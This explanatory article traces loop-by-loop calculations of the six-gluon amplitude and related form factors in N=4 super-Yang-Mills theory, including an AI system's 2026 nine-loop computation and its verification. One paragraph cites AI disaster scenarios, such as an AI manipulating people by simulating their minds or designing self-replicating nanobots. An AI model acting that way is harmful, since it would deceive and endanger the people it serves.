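Dixon and Zhenjie Li used a sewing matrix to compute another three-particle form factor at eight loops, for the operator tr φ³, which contains three scalar fields instead of two. Basso, Dixon and Alexander Tumanov had computed this form factor to six loops in 2024. Li had developed faster bootstrap algorithms as a doctoral student in Song He's group.

At one loop, the symbol of the tr φ³ form factor is

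¼ (A⊗B + B⊗A + B⊗C + C⊗B + C⊗A + A⊗C) − ½ (A⊗A + B⊗B + C⊗C)

This is the symbol of −½ [ln²(U/V) + ln²(V/W) + ln²(W/U)], which contains no dilogarithms. All the words end in A, B or C, whereas those of the tr φ² form factor end in M_U, M_V or M_W. The two-loop symbol has 18 different words, up to exchanges of U, V and W, compared with two for tr φ².

The two form factors have different backs but the same fronts, so Dixon and Li could reuse 1,495 functions of weight eight from the earlier work. These include 244 terms with constants that the symbol omits. The rules they had inferred from lower loops for the last letters allowed 403 backs. The sewing matrix therefore had 1,495 × 403 = 602,485 unknowns, compared with about 373,000 for the tr φ² symbol in 2022. The finished answer contains only 375 independent backs.

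The flux-tube expansion provided much of the information that fixed these unknowns. For tr φ², excitations come only in pairs, but for tr φ³ a single excitation can contribute, so the corrections to the collinear limit start at order T. At L loops, the highest power of ln T at this order is lnᴸT. Dixon and Li extended the terms with the two highest powers from the collinear limit to all momenta and built them into the ansatz. The terms with lower powers then fixed the remaining unknowns.

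Li's program SparseRREF solved the equations. It is designed for systems in which most coefficients are zero, and like the seven-loop code it works with remainders after division by a prime number. With the prime 101, for example, 1/3 becomes 34, since 3 × 34 = 102 leaves a remainder of 1. At the end the program has to convert the remainders back into fractions, which is ambiguous if the prime is small, because 34 could mean either 1/3 or the integer 34. Dixon and Li needed only one ten-digit prime, partly because the 504,153 unknowns in the symbol were all integers.

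They also completed the function, including its constants. Along most of the line U = V, it changes by a factor close to −16 from one loop order to the next, the factor that the cusp anomalous dimension approaches at very high order.

Antipodal duality does not map the tr φ³ result to a six-gluon amplitude. The duality turns A, B and C into m_u, m_v and m_w, so the reversed words would start with letters that cannot come first in the amplitude. Yet the tr φ² and tr φ³ form factors follow the same strict rules for neighbouring letters, and the only known explanation for those rules is the duality for tr φ². Dixon called this the main open question.

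Dixon and Li still relied on the tr φ² form factor for the six-gluon amplitude. In June 2026 they wrote that matching the amplitude to its known value on the parity-preserving surface would be "indispensable" for going beyond eight loops.

### Predicting coefficients with transformers

In 2024 Tianji Cai, Garrett Merz, François Charton and colleagues, including Dixon, tried to predict the coefficients of the tr φ² form factor instead of solving for them. In *Transforming the Bootstrap*, they trained transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, on symbols that physicists already knew.

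They treated the problem as translation. The input was a word, given one letter at a time, and the output was its coefficient, written as a sign followed by blocks of up to three digits. The networks had between 4.5 million and 245 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model has.

Separating zero from nonzero coefficients was easy. At six loops, a network that had seen 3% of the symbol classified 99.91% of the test words correctly, although the simple rules account for most of the zeros. Predicting the nonzero values took larger networks and much more data. These are the best results on words that the networks had not seen:

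| Loops | Training words | Share of the list | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 163,880 | 62% | 99.5% |
| 6 | 4,816,466 | 98% | 99.3% |
| 7, compressed | 7.3 million | over 99% | 99.1% |
| 7, compressed | 3 million | 41% | 94.9% |
| 7, compressed | 1 million | 14% | 78.2% |

At seven loops, the team used relations among the last four letters to shorten the list from 93 million words to 7.3 million. They estimated that training on the full list would have taken at least 43 days.

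The networks learned the size of a coefficient long before its sign. At six loops, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long stretch of training, because the sizes were almost all correct and the signs were no better than chance.

In a second experiment, the team trained a network to predict a word's coefficient from coefficients one loop lower. They struck out two of the word's letters in every possible way and gave the network only the coefficients of the resulting shorter words. For the two-loop word A⊗A⊗A⊗M_V, striking out two letters leaves A⊗A three times and A⊗M_V three times. Their one-loop coefficients are 0 and −1, so the input is three 0s and three −1s in a fixed order, and the correct output is 2. A six-loop word has 66 of these shorter words. After training on about 757,500 six-loop words, a network predicted more than 98% of the test coefficients correctly. This suggested a regular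 connection between loop orders that nobody had yet written down.

A guess is useful here because physicists can check it exactly. Integrability, for example, relates the coefficients of four words that differ only in two neighbouring letters. The coefficients of the words with A⊗B and A⊗C in that position must have the same sum as those of the words with B⊗A and C⊗A. In one five-loop case, which uses the square-root versions of A, B and C, the first two coefficients are 72 and −88 and the other two are −72 and 56, so both sums are −16. If a candidate satisfies every relation of this kind, it is the symbol of an actual function, and comparing that function with the flux-tube expansion shows whether it is the form factor.

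The 2024 networks could not have produced a nine-loop symbol, however. In the first experiment they filled gaps in an answer physicists already had, and at six loops they trained on 98% of it. At 99.3% accuracy, about 200 million of the 30 billion nine-loop coefficients would be wrong. The second method could in principle learn the step from seven loops to eight and then attempt the step to nine. But the coefficients grow quickly with each loop, so the network would have to predict numbers much larger than those in its training data. The team wanted to find out whether transformers could learn these structures at all, and did not try to optimise performance.

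### From 2025 to 2026

Most of the same team then looked for exact formulas behind the predictions. *Recurrent Features of Amplitudes in Planar N=4 Super-Yang-Mills Theory* (2025) presents patterns they found in the coefficients, including some that connect different loop orders.

By May 2026, according to Pagès, the project was testing a new type of network that receives a relation with part of it hidden and has to predict the missing part. In one example, the coefficients of three five-loop words, −28, −36 and 64, must add up to zero, so any two determine the third. The results were still preliminary, and the team planned to train on symbols compressed with a sewing matrix. The team also had to choose which fronts and backs to use. Different choices describe the same symbol, but some give equations that are easier to solve because they have fewer terms and no fractions.

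In *Learning Scattering Amplitudes with Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, Velie, Jha and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced how much of the answer had to be known in advance. Their transformer proposes a coefficient for one word, and the exact relations then fix any other coefficients they can. When the relations are not enough, a tree search like those in Go programs tries different proposals and abandons any that violate a relation.

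They tested this on the five-loop form factor, compressed to 12,543 words. Starting from as little as 5% of the coefficients, the program recovered all the others, up to a cyclic relabelling. The relations supplied roughly 70% of the words before the search began. The 5% stood in for the small share of coefficients that physicists can predict from general formulas at any loop order. Velie and colleagues submitted the work on 19 September 2026, six days before Anthropic published its result. They had not yet demonstrated the method at nine loops.

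### Von Hippel's challenge

On 7 August 2026 von Hippel published *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (2026) on his blog, 4 gravitons. He had noticed that experts tend to doubt AI until it reaches their own subject. After a computer beat the world chess champion, Go players could say that their game was too complex, until AlphaGo proved them wrong. Von Hippel knew he might be repeating the mistake, but he thought his former field was special. He wrote that he would start to worry if AI solved one of its big problems, and he named several:

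- finding out whether N=8 supergravity, a theory of gravity with the maximum amount of supersymmetry, gives infinite answers at seven loops
- computing the six-particle amplitude in N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory at nine loops
- going one loop beyond the state of the art in gravitational-wave or collider physics

The AI would have to succeed with the computing resources available to an academic. Researchers could in principle solve any of these problems with known methods and enough computing power, so success with an enormous budget would not have impressed him. He also excluded the "student-level results" that AI had already produced in the field.

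Von Hippel chose a computation over a proof because the difficulty of a computation is easier to judge. Progress in mathematics comes from new ideas, and nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until someone finds it. "Computation felt more solid," he wrote in his later post for Anthropic. The work required grows exponentially or faster with each loop, and he knew how hard these calculations were from his own work on five, six and seven loops.

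The budget condition also came from the debate about dangerous AI. In some disaster scenarios, an AI designs self-replicating nanobots from computer models of molecules, or manipulates people by simulating their minds. Critics reply that no one could build enough computers for this. Von Hippel reasoned that an AI that could do these things would have to get around the computing limit, so he wanted to see whether AI could get past a limit that experts took seriously.

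The nine-loop problem already had "a clear recipe", as he put it in *It Got to My Field* (2026). He had expected the recipe to require a lot of computing power, and thought anyone without that much power would need a new technique.

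## Claude's two nine-loop calculations, August 2026

Liam Fitzpatrick and Siddharth Mishra-Sharma, two physicists at Anthropic, read von Hippel's challenge and gave the nine-loop problem to Claude. At the end of August 2026 they told von Hippel that Claude had solved it. Claude calculated the amplitude in two ways. One applied the bootstrap directly to the amplitude and gave the complete MHV function. The other started from the three-gluon form factor and gave the amplitude's symbol on the parity-preserving surface. The two results agree where they overlap. Each calculation would cost an ordinary customer $1,000 to $2,000.

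### The run

Fitzpatrick and Mishra-Sharma used the model Fable 5.1 in Claude Science, Anthropic's system for scientific work. According to the Russian news site SecurityLab (2026), in *Claude самостоятельно решил задачу квантовой физики за прежним пределом человеческих расчётов*, the model can work on one problem in this system for a long time, running programs, analysing the output and correcting its own mistakes.

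The prompt was a single request to compute the six-particle (hexagon) amplitude in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory at nine loops, with no suggested method. In a further message, the researcher said they were going to sleep and would be away for several hours. They told Claude to keep calculating until someone told it to stop, and to report its progress every four to six hours. 新智元 quotes both messages. From then on, the two physicists mostly told Claude to continue and asked about its progress.

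According to 张, the run took several days. Von Hippel had published his challenge on 7 August, so Anthropic's whole effort took less than four weeks.

Fable 5.1 was not yet public when Claude first solved the problem. According to 新智元, Anthropic released the model on 1 September, a few days after Fitzpatrick and Mishra-Sharma had contacted von Hippel. 张 calls it a public model, which was true by the announcement on 25 September. Von Hippel wrote on 4 gravitons that Anthropic had not used an internal model, which is consistent with the release date if he meant that Anthropic had not kept a stronger model for itself. Other scientists could soon try similar problems with Fable 5.1, and he expected them to find out quickly if Anthropic had exaggerated.

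The evidence that Claude worked almost alone comes from Anthropic. Von Hippel has not seen the run's logs. He found the two physicists' account believable because they could look up details whenever he asked, and because the account matched what he expected of Claude Science. Anthropic paid him for his guest post but could only propose light edits, and he signed no agreement with the company.

### What Claude produced

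The nine-loop result covers the MHV amplitude but not the NMHV amplitude. 韩 confirms that Anthropic obtained it as a function and not only as a symbol, so physicists can use it to calculate E⁽⁹⁾ for given values of u, v and w.

| | Direct route | Form-factor route |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | functions of u, v and w | functions of U, V and W |
| Uses antipodal duality | no | yes |
| Result for the amplitude | complete function | symbol |
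| Where it applies | all momenta | parity-preserving surface |

SecurityLab reports that only one calculation has produced the complete function. That must be the direct calculation, because the form-factor method covers only the surface and antipodal duality cannot predict terms with a factor of π.

Claude delivered its answer in a format that Dixon's team had already established, according to 新智元. The team's public archive, SLAC's *Cosmically Normalized Six-Point Amplitudes*, specifies each earlier amplitude by its first derivatives and its value at u = v = w = 1. The one-loop function shows why this is enough. Its derivatives are

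dE⁽¹⁾ = ln u d ln m_u + ln v d ln m_v + ln w d ln m_w

and its value at u = v = w = 1 is zero. To find E⁽¹⁾ at another point, one starts from zero and adds up the changes along a path to that point. Along the line u = v = w from 1 to 1/4, they add up to −5.82, the value that the three dilogarithms give.

At higher loops, the logarithms in this formula become functions of weight 2L − 1. The archive specifies them in the same way, by their derivatives and their values at one point, and does the same for the functions in those derivatives until it reaches known functions. It includes an 80-megabyte list of all allowed functions up to weight 11. In this format, a nine-loop amplitude is a large collection of tables of rational numbers, together with constants such as zeta values.

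Anthropic's team published the full set of data, with reference values and a description of the checks. 张 reports that the files are on Zenodo, a public archive for research data. Other physicists can use them to test the answer, but they cannot rerun the calculation or look for mistakes in the code, because the team did not publish the programs that Claude wrote.

### The direct route

In the direct route, Claude used the same bootstrap that physicists had used to reach seven loops. It wrote the program in Python with SymPy, a free library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy can work with formulas and exact fractions, so it doesn't have to round 1/3 to 0.3333. Python is a surprising choice for such a large problem because it usually runs much more slowly than C++, the language in which Dixon and his co-authors had written special code for seven loops.

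Judging from the earlier results, the list would contain almost 90,000 symbols at weight 18. If the symmetries and the rule for the last letter removed the same proportions as at six loops, the symmetries would leave about 14,000 unknowns and the rule would reduce those to about 6,000. A modern computer can easily solve a system of that size.

Constructing the list is much harder than choosing from it. Weight 17 would have more than 50,000 symbols, and attaching each of the nine letters to each one would give nearly half a million unknowns for the last step. Claude may have used one of the shortcuts from the seven-loop and eight-loop calculations, or a different one. Press accounts do not describe this step, and nobody outside the team can reconstruct it without the programs.

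The collinear and multi-Regge limits would probably not have been enough to single out one function, because the 2019 paper on six and seven loops showed that they are sufficient only through five loops. Claude would therefore have needed more information, for example from the flux-tube expansion or the formula for the amplitude near u = v = w = 0, both of which are available at every loop order.

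The direct route did not need antipodal duality. SecurityLab and 新智元 both mention the duality only in connection with the form factor, and all the conditions in the bootstrap concern the amplitude itself. Dixon and Li, however, had expected calculations beyond eight loops to require the amplitude's known value on the parity-preserving surface.

The program also needed only modest computing power, running for about a week on 96 processor cores, or roughly 16,000 core-hours. Bourjaily and colleagues had used about 22,200 core-hours just to set up the equations for their 12-loop integrand. Claude used a known technique and a computer that a university group could rent, contrary to von Hippel's expectation.

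### The form-factor route

The second calculation followed the strategy Dixon and Liu used at eight loops. Claude first computed the three-gluon form factor for the operator tr φ² at nine loops, which nobody had published, and then translated the form factor's symbol into the amplitude's.

The first obstacle was that the established method had 1.85 million unknowns. According to 新智元, Claude used antipodal duality to guess part of the answer in advance, then used symmetry to remove duplicate unknowns. These steps reduced the number of unknowns by a factor of 24, to about 76,000.

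Symmetry can account for a factor of about six. There are six ways to arrange U, V and W, and the form factor is the same for all of them, so most unknowns come in groups of six equal ones. At five loops, this symmetry reduced 6,654 unknowns to 1,219, a factor of 5.5. The duality must then account for the remaining factor of about four.

新智元 does not specify which part Claude guessed. The last letters of the form factor's words are a natural candidate. The duality reverses every word, so they correspond to the first letters of the amplitude's words, which physicists understand much better.

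The last two letters show how this works:

1. The rules for neighbouring letters and last letters allow nine endings in the form factor. These are M_U⊗M_U, A⊗M_V and A⊗M_W, together with the versions in which U, V and W trade places.
2. Reversing and translating A⊗M_V gives an amplitude word that begins with b⊗m_u, apart from a factor of ½. In the same way, A⊗M_W gives one that begins with c⊗m_u.
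3. In the amplitude, b⊗m_u and c⊗m_u can appear only in the combination b⊗m_u + c⊗m_u, which is the symbol of −2 Li₂(1 − 1/u).
4. In the form factor, A⊗M_V and A⊗M_W must therefore have the same coefficient whenever the letters before them are the same.

The six mixed endings combine into three pairs in this way, which leaves six independent endings instead of nine. The one-loop and two-loop symbols satisfy this rule. For instance, A⊗A⊗A⊗M_V and A⊗A⊗A⊗M_W both have coefficient 2 in the two-loop symbol.

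A finished L-loop form factor gives complete rules only for the last L letters. Through the duality, the list of allowed amplitude functions gives rules for longer endings without requiring a finished form factor at the next order. The public list goes up to weight 11, so it could give rules for up to 11 of the 18 letters at nine loops.

Using the unproven duality in this way carries limited risk, because if it failed at nine loops, a guess based on it would probably contradict the other conditions. The equations would then have no solution, but in Claude's calculation they had exactly one.

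Reducing the number of unknowns to 76,000 solved the memory problem. A full square table shrinks from 27 terabytes to 46 gigabytes, which fits in a large workstation's memory. The time to solve a full system grows as the cube of the number of unknowns, so it falls by a factor of about 14,000. The actual reductions were probably smaller, because most entries are zero. Dixon and Li's program had already handled 602,485 unknowns for the tr φ³ form factor, so the main difficulty with 76,000 was setting up the equations correctly.

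Claude did all the arithmetic with whole numbers because the program had to detect when a number was exactly zero. If two equations are the same, subtracting one from the other should leave zero, but rounding in ordinary decimal arithmetic can leave a tiny number such as 10⁻¹⁶. The program may then treat that number as new information and use it to give an unknown the wrong value.

As in earlier bootstrap programs, the whole numbers were remainders after division by a large prime, and Claude could repeat the calculation with other primes as a check. For example, if a coefficient is −88, dividing by the prime 101 leaves a remainder of 13, so the coefficient could be 13 or −88. Dividing by the prime 103 leaves a remainder of 15, which rules out 13. Together, the two remainders identify any whole number between −5,201 and 5,201. Claude's primes were much larger, so each one covered a much wider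 range.

A second prime also catches a rarer error. Dividing 202 by 101 leaves a remainder of zero, so a program using that prime would treat 202 as zero and might discard a useful equation. With 103 the remainder is 99, so the two calculations would disagree.

Claude then translated the form factor's symbol back into the amplitude's by reversing every 18-letter word and replacing its letters. According to 新智元, the amplitude's symbol on the surface has more than 30 billion terms, up from 1.67 billion at eight loops. The form factor's symbol has the same number of terms, because the translation turns each word into exactly one other word. The count agrees with Pagès's May estimate of about 30 billion. The increase by a factor of 18 matches the increase from seven loops to eight. Only 0.03% of the possible words appear, half the share at eight loops.

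These 30 billion terms do not include the words in the amplitude's symbol that contain y letters. Dixon and Liu had needed a long separate calculation to find those words at eight loops, but Claude already had them from the direct route.

### Where the two routes agree

Both calculations give the amplitude's symbol on the parity-preserving surface, so they can be compared there. Removing every word that contains a y letter from the direct route's symbol should leave the translated symbol of the form factor.

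The two results agree on all 107,053 nonzero coefficients. 张 gives the number as more than 100,000 and does not explain what the coefficients multiply. There are too few to be the coefficients of individual words, which number more than 30 billion. They most likely belong to a compressed form of the symbol, like the sewing matrix, in which one number multiplies a combination of words. In that case, each coefficient stands for about 280,000 words on average, and an error in one would make the coefficients of many words wrong.

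Agreement on the surface is also good evidence that the rest of the symbol is correct. Very few allowed functions have a symbol that vanishes there, and at eight loops only three of them had the right symmetry. The number at nine loops is probably larger, but still small compared with the tens of thousands of candidates. A mistake in the direct route would therefore go unnoticed only if the error it caused in the symbol vanished on the surface.

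The constants do not appear in the symbol, so the form-factor route does not check terms such as π² times a function of weight 16. An error in such a term would change the amplitude's value but not any of the 107,053 coefficients. Physicists have to test these terms in other ways, for example by comparing the function with its known limits.

The comparison is convincing only if the routes are independent, as 张 says they are. They use different variables, letters and systems of equations, so the same coding error is unlikely to affect both. But the form-factor route began with a guess based on antipodal duality. The routes are separate if Claude took that guess from general rules for the amplitude or from results at lower loops, but if it used its own nine-loop amplitude, part of the agreement was guaranteed. The logs or the programs would show where the guess came from.

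The same model did both calculations and relied on the same published papers, so a misunderstanding of those papers could in principle have affected both. Dixon, whose papers made up most of that literature, later checked the result himself.

### What it cost

Running the code cost far less than running the model. These are the figures for the direct route:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 96 processor cores for about a week | about $100 |
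| Fable 5.1 | roughly $900 to $1,900 |
| Total | $1,000 to $2,000 |

The second row is the difference between the other two. The form-factor route also cost between $1,000 and $2,000 in total, but press accounts do not separate its computing costs from its model costs.

The totals are Anthropic's estimates of what an ordinary user would pay, not the company's own expenses. Von Hippel's remark that Anthropic paid "$1,000 or so" rounds the figure for one route, and the "few thousand dollars" in several news reports is for both. The estimates do not include the two physicists' time or any failed attempts before the successful ones. Press accounts do not mention whether there were any.

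The $100 for computing is based on a low rental price, about 0.6 cents per core-hour. At several times that price, the total would still fit within a small research budget. Von Hippel noted that he had applied for grants that included more money than this for a single year's travel.

He found it strange that the model accounted for at least 90% of the cost. He estimated that the project used about ten times as much computing power as it would have if a human had written the code. But this comparison leaves out the human's salary. Dixon's group had been working on nine loops since 2023, and even one month of a physicist's time would normally cost more than either of Claude's calculations.

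Von Hippel also compared the cost with the $15 million that OpenAI spent on the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about the equations of fluid flow. He considered the nine-loop amplitude much easier because physicists had already published the method. Each route cost $1,500, about one ten-thousandth of what OpenAI spent.

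## Checks, a second group and the question of credit, September 2026

Claude had finished the nine-loop amplitude by the end of August, but Anthropic did not publish it until 25 September. In the meantime Lance Dixon, co-author of the eight-loop calculation, spent two weeks checking the answer and concluded that it was correct. A group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences published the nine-loop symbol eight days before Anthropic's announcement.

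| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| End of August | Anthropic's two physicists tell von Hippel that Claude has solved the problem |
| 1 September | Anthropic contacts Dixon, on the day it releases Fable 5.1 |
| Early September | Von Hippel hears that Song He's group has reached nine loops too |
| About 15 September | Dixon finishes his check |
| 17 September | He's group posts its data |
| 25 September | Anthropic announces Claude's result |

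Most of these dates come from 新智元. The date for the end of Dixon's check follows from its reported length.

### Anthropic's own tests

Claude's two routes had already given the same symbol where they overlap. Anthropic's team also had a test against the known eight-loop result. SecurityLab reports that Claude's programs reproduced it, and that 1,000 randomly chosen coefficients all matched the published values.

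A sample of 1,000 coefficients is good at detecting widespread errors but less reliable for rare ones. If 1% of the coefficients were wrong, all 1,000 would match only about once in 23,000 attempts. If 0.1% were wrong, all 1,000 would still match 37% of the time. However, isolated errors are unlikely in a bootstrap because the equations tie each coefficient to many others.

A test at eight loops cannot reveal a problem that first appears at nine. The collinear and multi-Regge limits, for example, determine the amplitude through five loops but not at six, so a program that relied on them could have reproduced the five-loop amplitude and still lacked the information needed for six.

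### Dixon's two-week check

Dixon had worked on every record-setting calculation of this amplitude from three loops to eight. Press accounts give the length and outcome of his check but do not list the tests he ran.

He had no nine-loop amplitude of his own to compare with Claude's. But physicists have formulas for the amplitude's behaviour in several limits at every loop order, and he and Liu had used them to test the eight-loop result. The simplest to write down is the 2020 formula for the origin, where u, v and w all go to zero. Along the line u = v = w = x, as x becomes very small, it gives the L-loop term of ln E as

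α_L ln²x + β_L

where β_L is a constant and

α_L = (−1)ᴸ · 3/(4π²) · 16ᴸ/L · (1 + 1/3²ᴸ + 1/5²ᴸ + …)

At one loop the series in brackets adds up to π²/8, so α₁ = −3/2. The three dilogarithms in E⁽¹⁾ give the same value, since each approaches −½ ln²x − π²/6. At two loops α₂ = π², and at nine loops α₉ is about −580 million.

This test is demanding because a function with 18 nested integrations can contain every power of ln x up to ln¹⁸x. In the nine-loop term of ln E, the coefficients of ln³x through ln¹⁸x must all be zero.

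The two-loop formula shows how such a cancellation works. Near the origin, four parts of R₆⁽²⁾ contain ln⁴x:

| Part of the two-loop formula | Coefficient of ln⁴x |
|---|---|
| the three L₄ terms | 1/128 |
| the three Li₄ terms | 8/128 |
| the squared sum of dilogarithms | −36/128 |
| J⁴/24 | 27/128 |

The terms add up to zero. If someone had copied the last term with the wrong sign, the total would be −54/128, and the mistake would be obvious. A nine-loop function has far more terms, and a single wrong sign could stop several powers from cancelling.

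The function's behavior near the origin also depends on constants that a symbol omits. For example, β₁ is −π²/2, which comes entirely from such constants. Tests of the complete function there can therefore detect errors that Claude's form-factor route could not, because that route produced only a symbol.

Agreement in a single limit is not enough to show that Claude's function is correct, because a wrong function can still match the true amplitude in that limit. The conjectured formula that failed at six loops, for example, still gave the right multi-Regge limit. For a wrong function to pass all the known tests, its difference from the true amplitude would have to obey the rules for neighbouring letters, have the amplitude's symmetries, and vanish at the origin, in the multi-Regge limit, in the self-crossing limit and at every order of the flux-tube expansion that anyone compared. At six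 loops, no such difference was left after the terms of order T² were taken into account.

Claude may have used some of this information in its calculation, and any conditions it used cannot also serve as tests of the result. But the bootstrap needs only a small part of what the formulas provide, and at eight loops the rest was available for tests.

One of the eight-loop tests compared the result with the NMHV amplitude one loop lower. This test was probably not available at nine loops, because Dixon and Dulat's unpublished NMHV result stopped at seven loops.

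Dixon said that while he was checking Claude's result, Claude was also checking all his group's earlier work. The nine-loop calculation relied on the alphabet of nine letters, the extended Steinmann relations and other rules that nobody has proved at every loop order, so its success is evidence for them.

The symbol now has more support than the constants, which only the direct route produced. However, SecurityLab reports that the team tested separate parts of the function in several ways. 张 describes Dixon's verification as independent but adds that physicists still have to examine the details of the method.

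### The group in Beijing

On 17 September, Song He, Jirong Jing and Xiang Li posted their own data on Zenodo. Song He works at the Institute of Theoretical Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and is best known for the Cachazo–He–Yuan formulas, which express tree-level amplitudes of gluons and other particles as integrals over points on a sphere. Dixon's collaborator Zhenjie Li came from the same group.

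The dataset contains the symbol of the six-gluon amplitude at every order from two loops to nine. Physicists already knew the amplitude through eight loops, so users can compare those orders with published results before using the ninth.

On his blog, 4 gravitons, von Hippel credits the group with "most of the result". The symbol covers all momenta, including the words with y letters, but lacks the constants needed to calculate the amplitude's value at a given point. Completing the function takes substantial work, and at eight loops it added more than 53,000 unknowns.

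The group used OpenAI's GPT-6, but gave it a smaller role than Claude had in Anthropic's project. According to Dixon, GPT-6 calculated some of the constraints, while people designed the overall method. Claude also had to choose the methods, write the programs and decide what to do when a system of equations did not fit in memory.

| | He, Jing and Li | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Public since | 17 September | 25 September |
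| Nine-loop MHV result | symbol | complete function |
| Work done by AI | some of the constraints | nearly all of the calculation |
| Work done by people | overall method | short prompts and requests for progress |

Han, writing in China Science Daily, credits He's group with the symbols of both the MHV and NMHV amplitudes at nine and ten loops, which is more than the September dataset covers.

Press accounts do not mention any comparison between the two nine-loop datasets. Dixon's two-week check ended at about the time He's group posted its files, so he probably did not use them. A comparison would be valuable because it would cover the symbol for all momenta, whereas Claude's second route covers only the surface.

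It would require some preparation, since the same symbol can look different in two files. With the letters a = u/(vw) and m_u = (1 − u)/u, for example, one word becomes six when written in the original letters:

a⊗m_u = u⊗(1 − u) − v⊗(1 − u) − w⊗(1 − u) − u⊗u + v⊗u + w⊗u

The two teams may also have divided out the divergences differently. If one symbol describes the remainder function R₆ and the other describes E, converting between them requires lower-loop results. The constant ρ would cause no difficulty, because it has no symbol. Once both files use the same conventions, every coefficient should match.

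An exact match would be stronger evidence for the symbol than the agreement between Claude's two routes, because different people using a different model would have obtained the same answer. It would still leave the constants untested.

### Payments and missing logs

Anthropic paid von Hippel, who announced the result, for his guest post, as the post discloses. It also gave usage credits to Dixon, who confirmed the result.

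Von Hippel explained his fee on his blog the same day. He is a freelance writer without a salary, and he asked for the fee because the post took time away from his paid journalism. The rate was roughly in the middle of what magazines and other outlets would have paid him. He avoided signing anything so that he could tell readers if Anthropic pressured him. The company asked him to clarify a few points and explain more of the science, but he did not change his conclusions. He does not expect further work from the company.

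These arrangements matter less for judging the amplitude than for judging the account of how Claude found it. Anyone with the necessary expertise can test the published function against the known limits, whatever Anthropic gave to Dixon or von Hippel. Dixon also had a professional reason to look for mistakes, since a correct answer meant his group had lost the race to nine loops. But a correct answer confirmed his methods, so he had some interest in the result being right.

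Checking the final coefficients cannot test the claim that Claude worked with almost no help, because they would look the same if a physicist had given hints, chosen among failed attempts or corrected a program. The logs would show whether that happened, but von Hippel has not seen them, and said he would look into them if a reason for suspicion came up. His trust in the two physicists' account makes the claim plausible, but is weaker evidence than Dixon's check of the amplitude.

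### Recipe or insight

The method had already been published, and nobody involved claims that Claude discovered a new principle of physics. An editors' comment published with 张's article calls AI a powerful partner that does not yet propose new problems or create new models. SecurityLab likewise concludes that the experiment does not show AI can invent a theory or find an unknown method.

Von Hippel largely agrees. Physicists already had a recipe for the problem, which they had "honed and explained over multiple papers", and solving it did not require the new technique he had expected. He thinks the result shows little about whether AI can make "field-defining breakthroughs" but a lot about what a theoretical physicist can now do with a spare $1,000. He insists that the recipe is not easy, but he was not surprised that an AI could follow it, because he had been watching what the best scientific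 systems could do. He expected people who had paid less attention to be more surprised.

Dixon puts more weight on the execution. He calls it a great success that a large language model can carry out a complicated recipe and organise the calculation by itself. He also thinks Claude may understand his 2019 and 2023 papers better than anyone except him and his co-authors. For him, the more profound moment will come when a model proposes new physical principles before people do.

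The history of the amplitude supports this distinction. As 张 notes, Dixon's collaborations went from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023. Much of that time went into finding ideas that made the next order possible: the Steinmann relations for five loops, the coaction principle for six and seven, and antipodal duality for eight. People discovered the last two by noticing patterns in finished answers that nobody had predicted. Claude's calculation used these ideas, and no report credits it with a new one like them.

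To follow the recipe, Claude still had to make decisions that the papers did not cover. It found a way to shrink the form-factor problem enough to fit in memory. It also completed the direct calculation without antipodal duality, which physicists had used to reach eight loops, as Dixon and Li note. Physicists cannot tell how inventive the direct calculation was, because Anthropic has not published the programs. Claude may have found a more efficient way to build functions of weight 18, which others could reuse at ten loops, or it may have implemented the known procedure unusually well.

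He's group of three physicists obtained the symbol at almost the same time as Claude, with limited help from GPT-6. This makes it less likely that nine loops required an exceptional insight, and suggests that the problem was ready to be solved. It also suggests that AI can speed up this kind of research without running the whole project.

### Who was first, and who should have known

He, Jing and Li were the first to publish a nine-loop symbol, and Anthropic was the first to publish the complete function. It is less clear which team finished first. Claude had its answer by the end of August, and von Hippel heard about the Chinese result only a few days later, but press accounts do not give the date He's group finished its calculation.

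Dixon's group had been trying to reach nine loops since 2023, but two other efforts got there first. He joked that people seemed to enjoy telling him that they had done it. He said that a machine had beaten him first, and then a team of humans and a machine had beaten him again.

Dixon said he was not heartbroken, for two reasons. His group had already been training transformers to predict amplitudes at higher loops, and Claude is also a transformer, though he guessed it was about a million times larger than theirs. Claude had also used methods that he and his collaborators had developed, and had delivered the answer in their format, which Dixon joked was its way of being polite to them. He added that most theoretical physicists he knew had long accepted that language models would change their subject, without knowing when it would happen to them, and that for him it happened on 1 September.

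Kyle Cranmer, a physicist who works with Dixon and co-authored *Transforming the Bootstrap*, wrote on X that he had just learned that Anthropic had beaten his group to publication and that he was still digesting the news. He was not entirely surprised, but he wished the group had had the time and resources to do the calculation itself.

Anthropic did not contact Dixon before starting. Von Hippel had expected it to, because AI companies had usually spoken to an academic in the field before working on a problem. OpenAI had done so for its preprint on half-collinear gluon amplitudes, which von Hippel discussed on his blog in March. He had also posted his challenge before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. When Anthropic solved the problem alone and approached Dixon afterwards, von Hippel felt "more than a little blindsided". He thought it would have been understandable for Dixon to be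 angry with him, and felt lucky that Dixon did not seem to be.

There are reasons for Anthropic's approach. Anyone is free to work on an open problem, and von Hippel had publicly invited AI companies to try this one. Advice from Dixon would also have made it harder to judge what Claude could do without an expert. Anthropic did give Dixon more than three weeks' notice before the announcement, and he used the time to check the answer.

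A short message in August would have let Dixon's group decide whether to continue, share its partial results or publish them first, without requiring him to give any advice. A small group that learns about a competitor only after the competitor has finished may get no paper of its own from years of preparation. Von Hippel has since told Anthropic that before trying the other problems on his list, it should contact one of the scientists working on them.

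## What the nine-loop data adds

Physicists already knew the six-gluon amplitude through eight loops, and the nine-loop result adds one more order. Von Hippel, on his blog 4 gravitons, calls it a significant next step in an ongoing research programme. Physicists can use the new order to test patterns from the first eight, such as how fast the terms grow and which letters can end a word. They cannot use it to predict collider results, because the planar N=4 theory does not describe real particles.

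### The public files

Before September 2026, the main public source was SLAC's archive. Besides the definitions of the amplitudes, it has shorter files for special cases. These are the main ones for the MHV amplitude:

| Contents | Loop orders |
|---|---|
| Definition by derivatives | 1 to 7 |
| Weight-11 functions left after five derivatives | 8 |
| Values at u = v = w = 1 | 1 to 8 |
| Amplitude on the lines (u, u, 1) and (u, 1, 1) | 1 to 8 |
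| Near-collinear limit, order T | up to 8 |
| Near-collinear limit, order T² | up to 7 |
| Multi-Regge limit | up to 8 |
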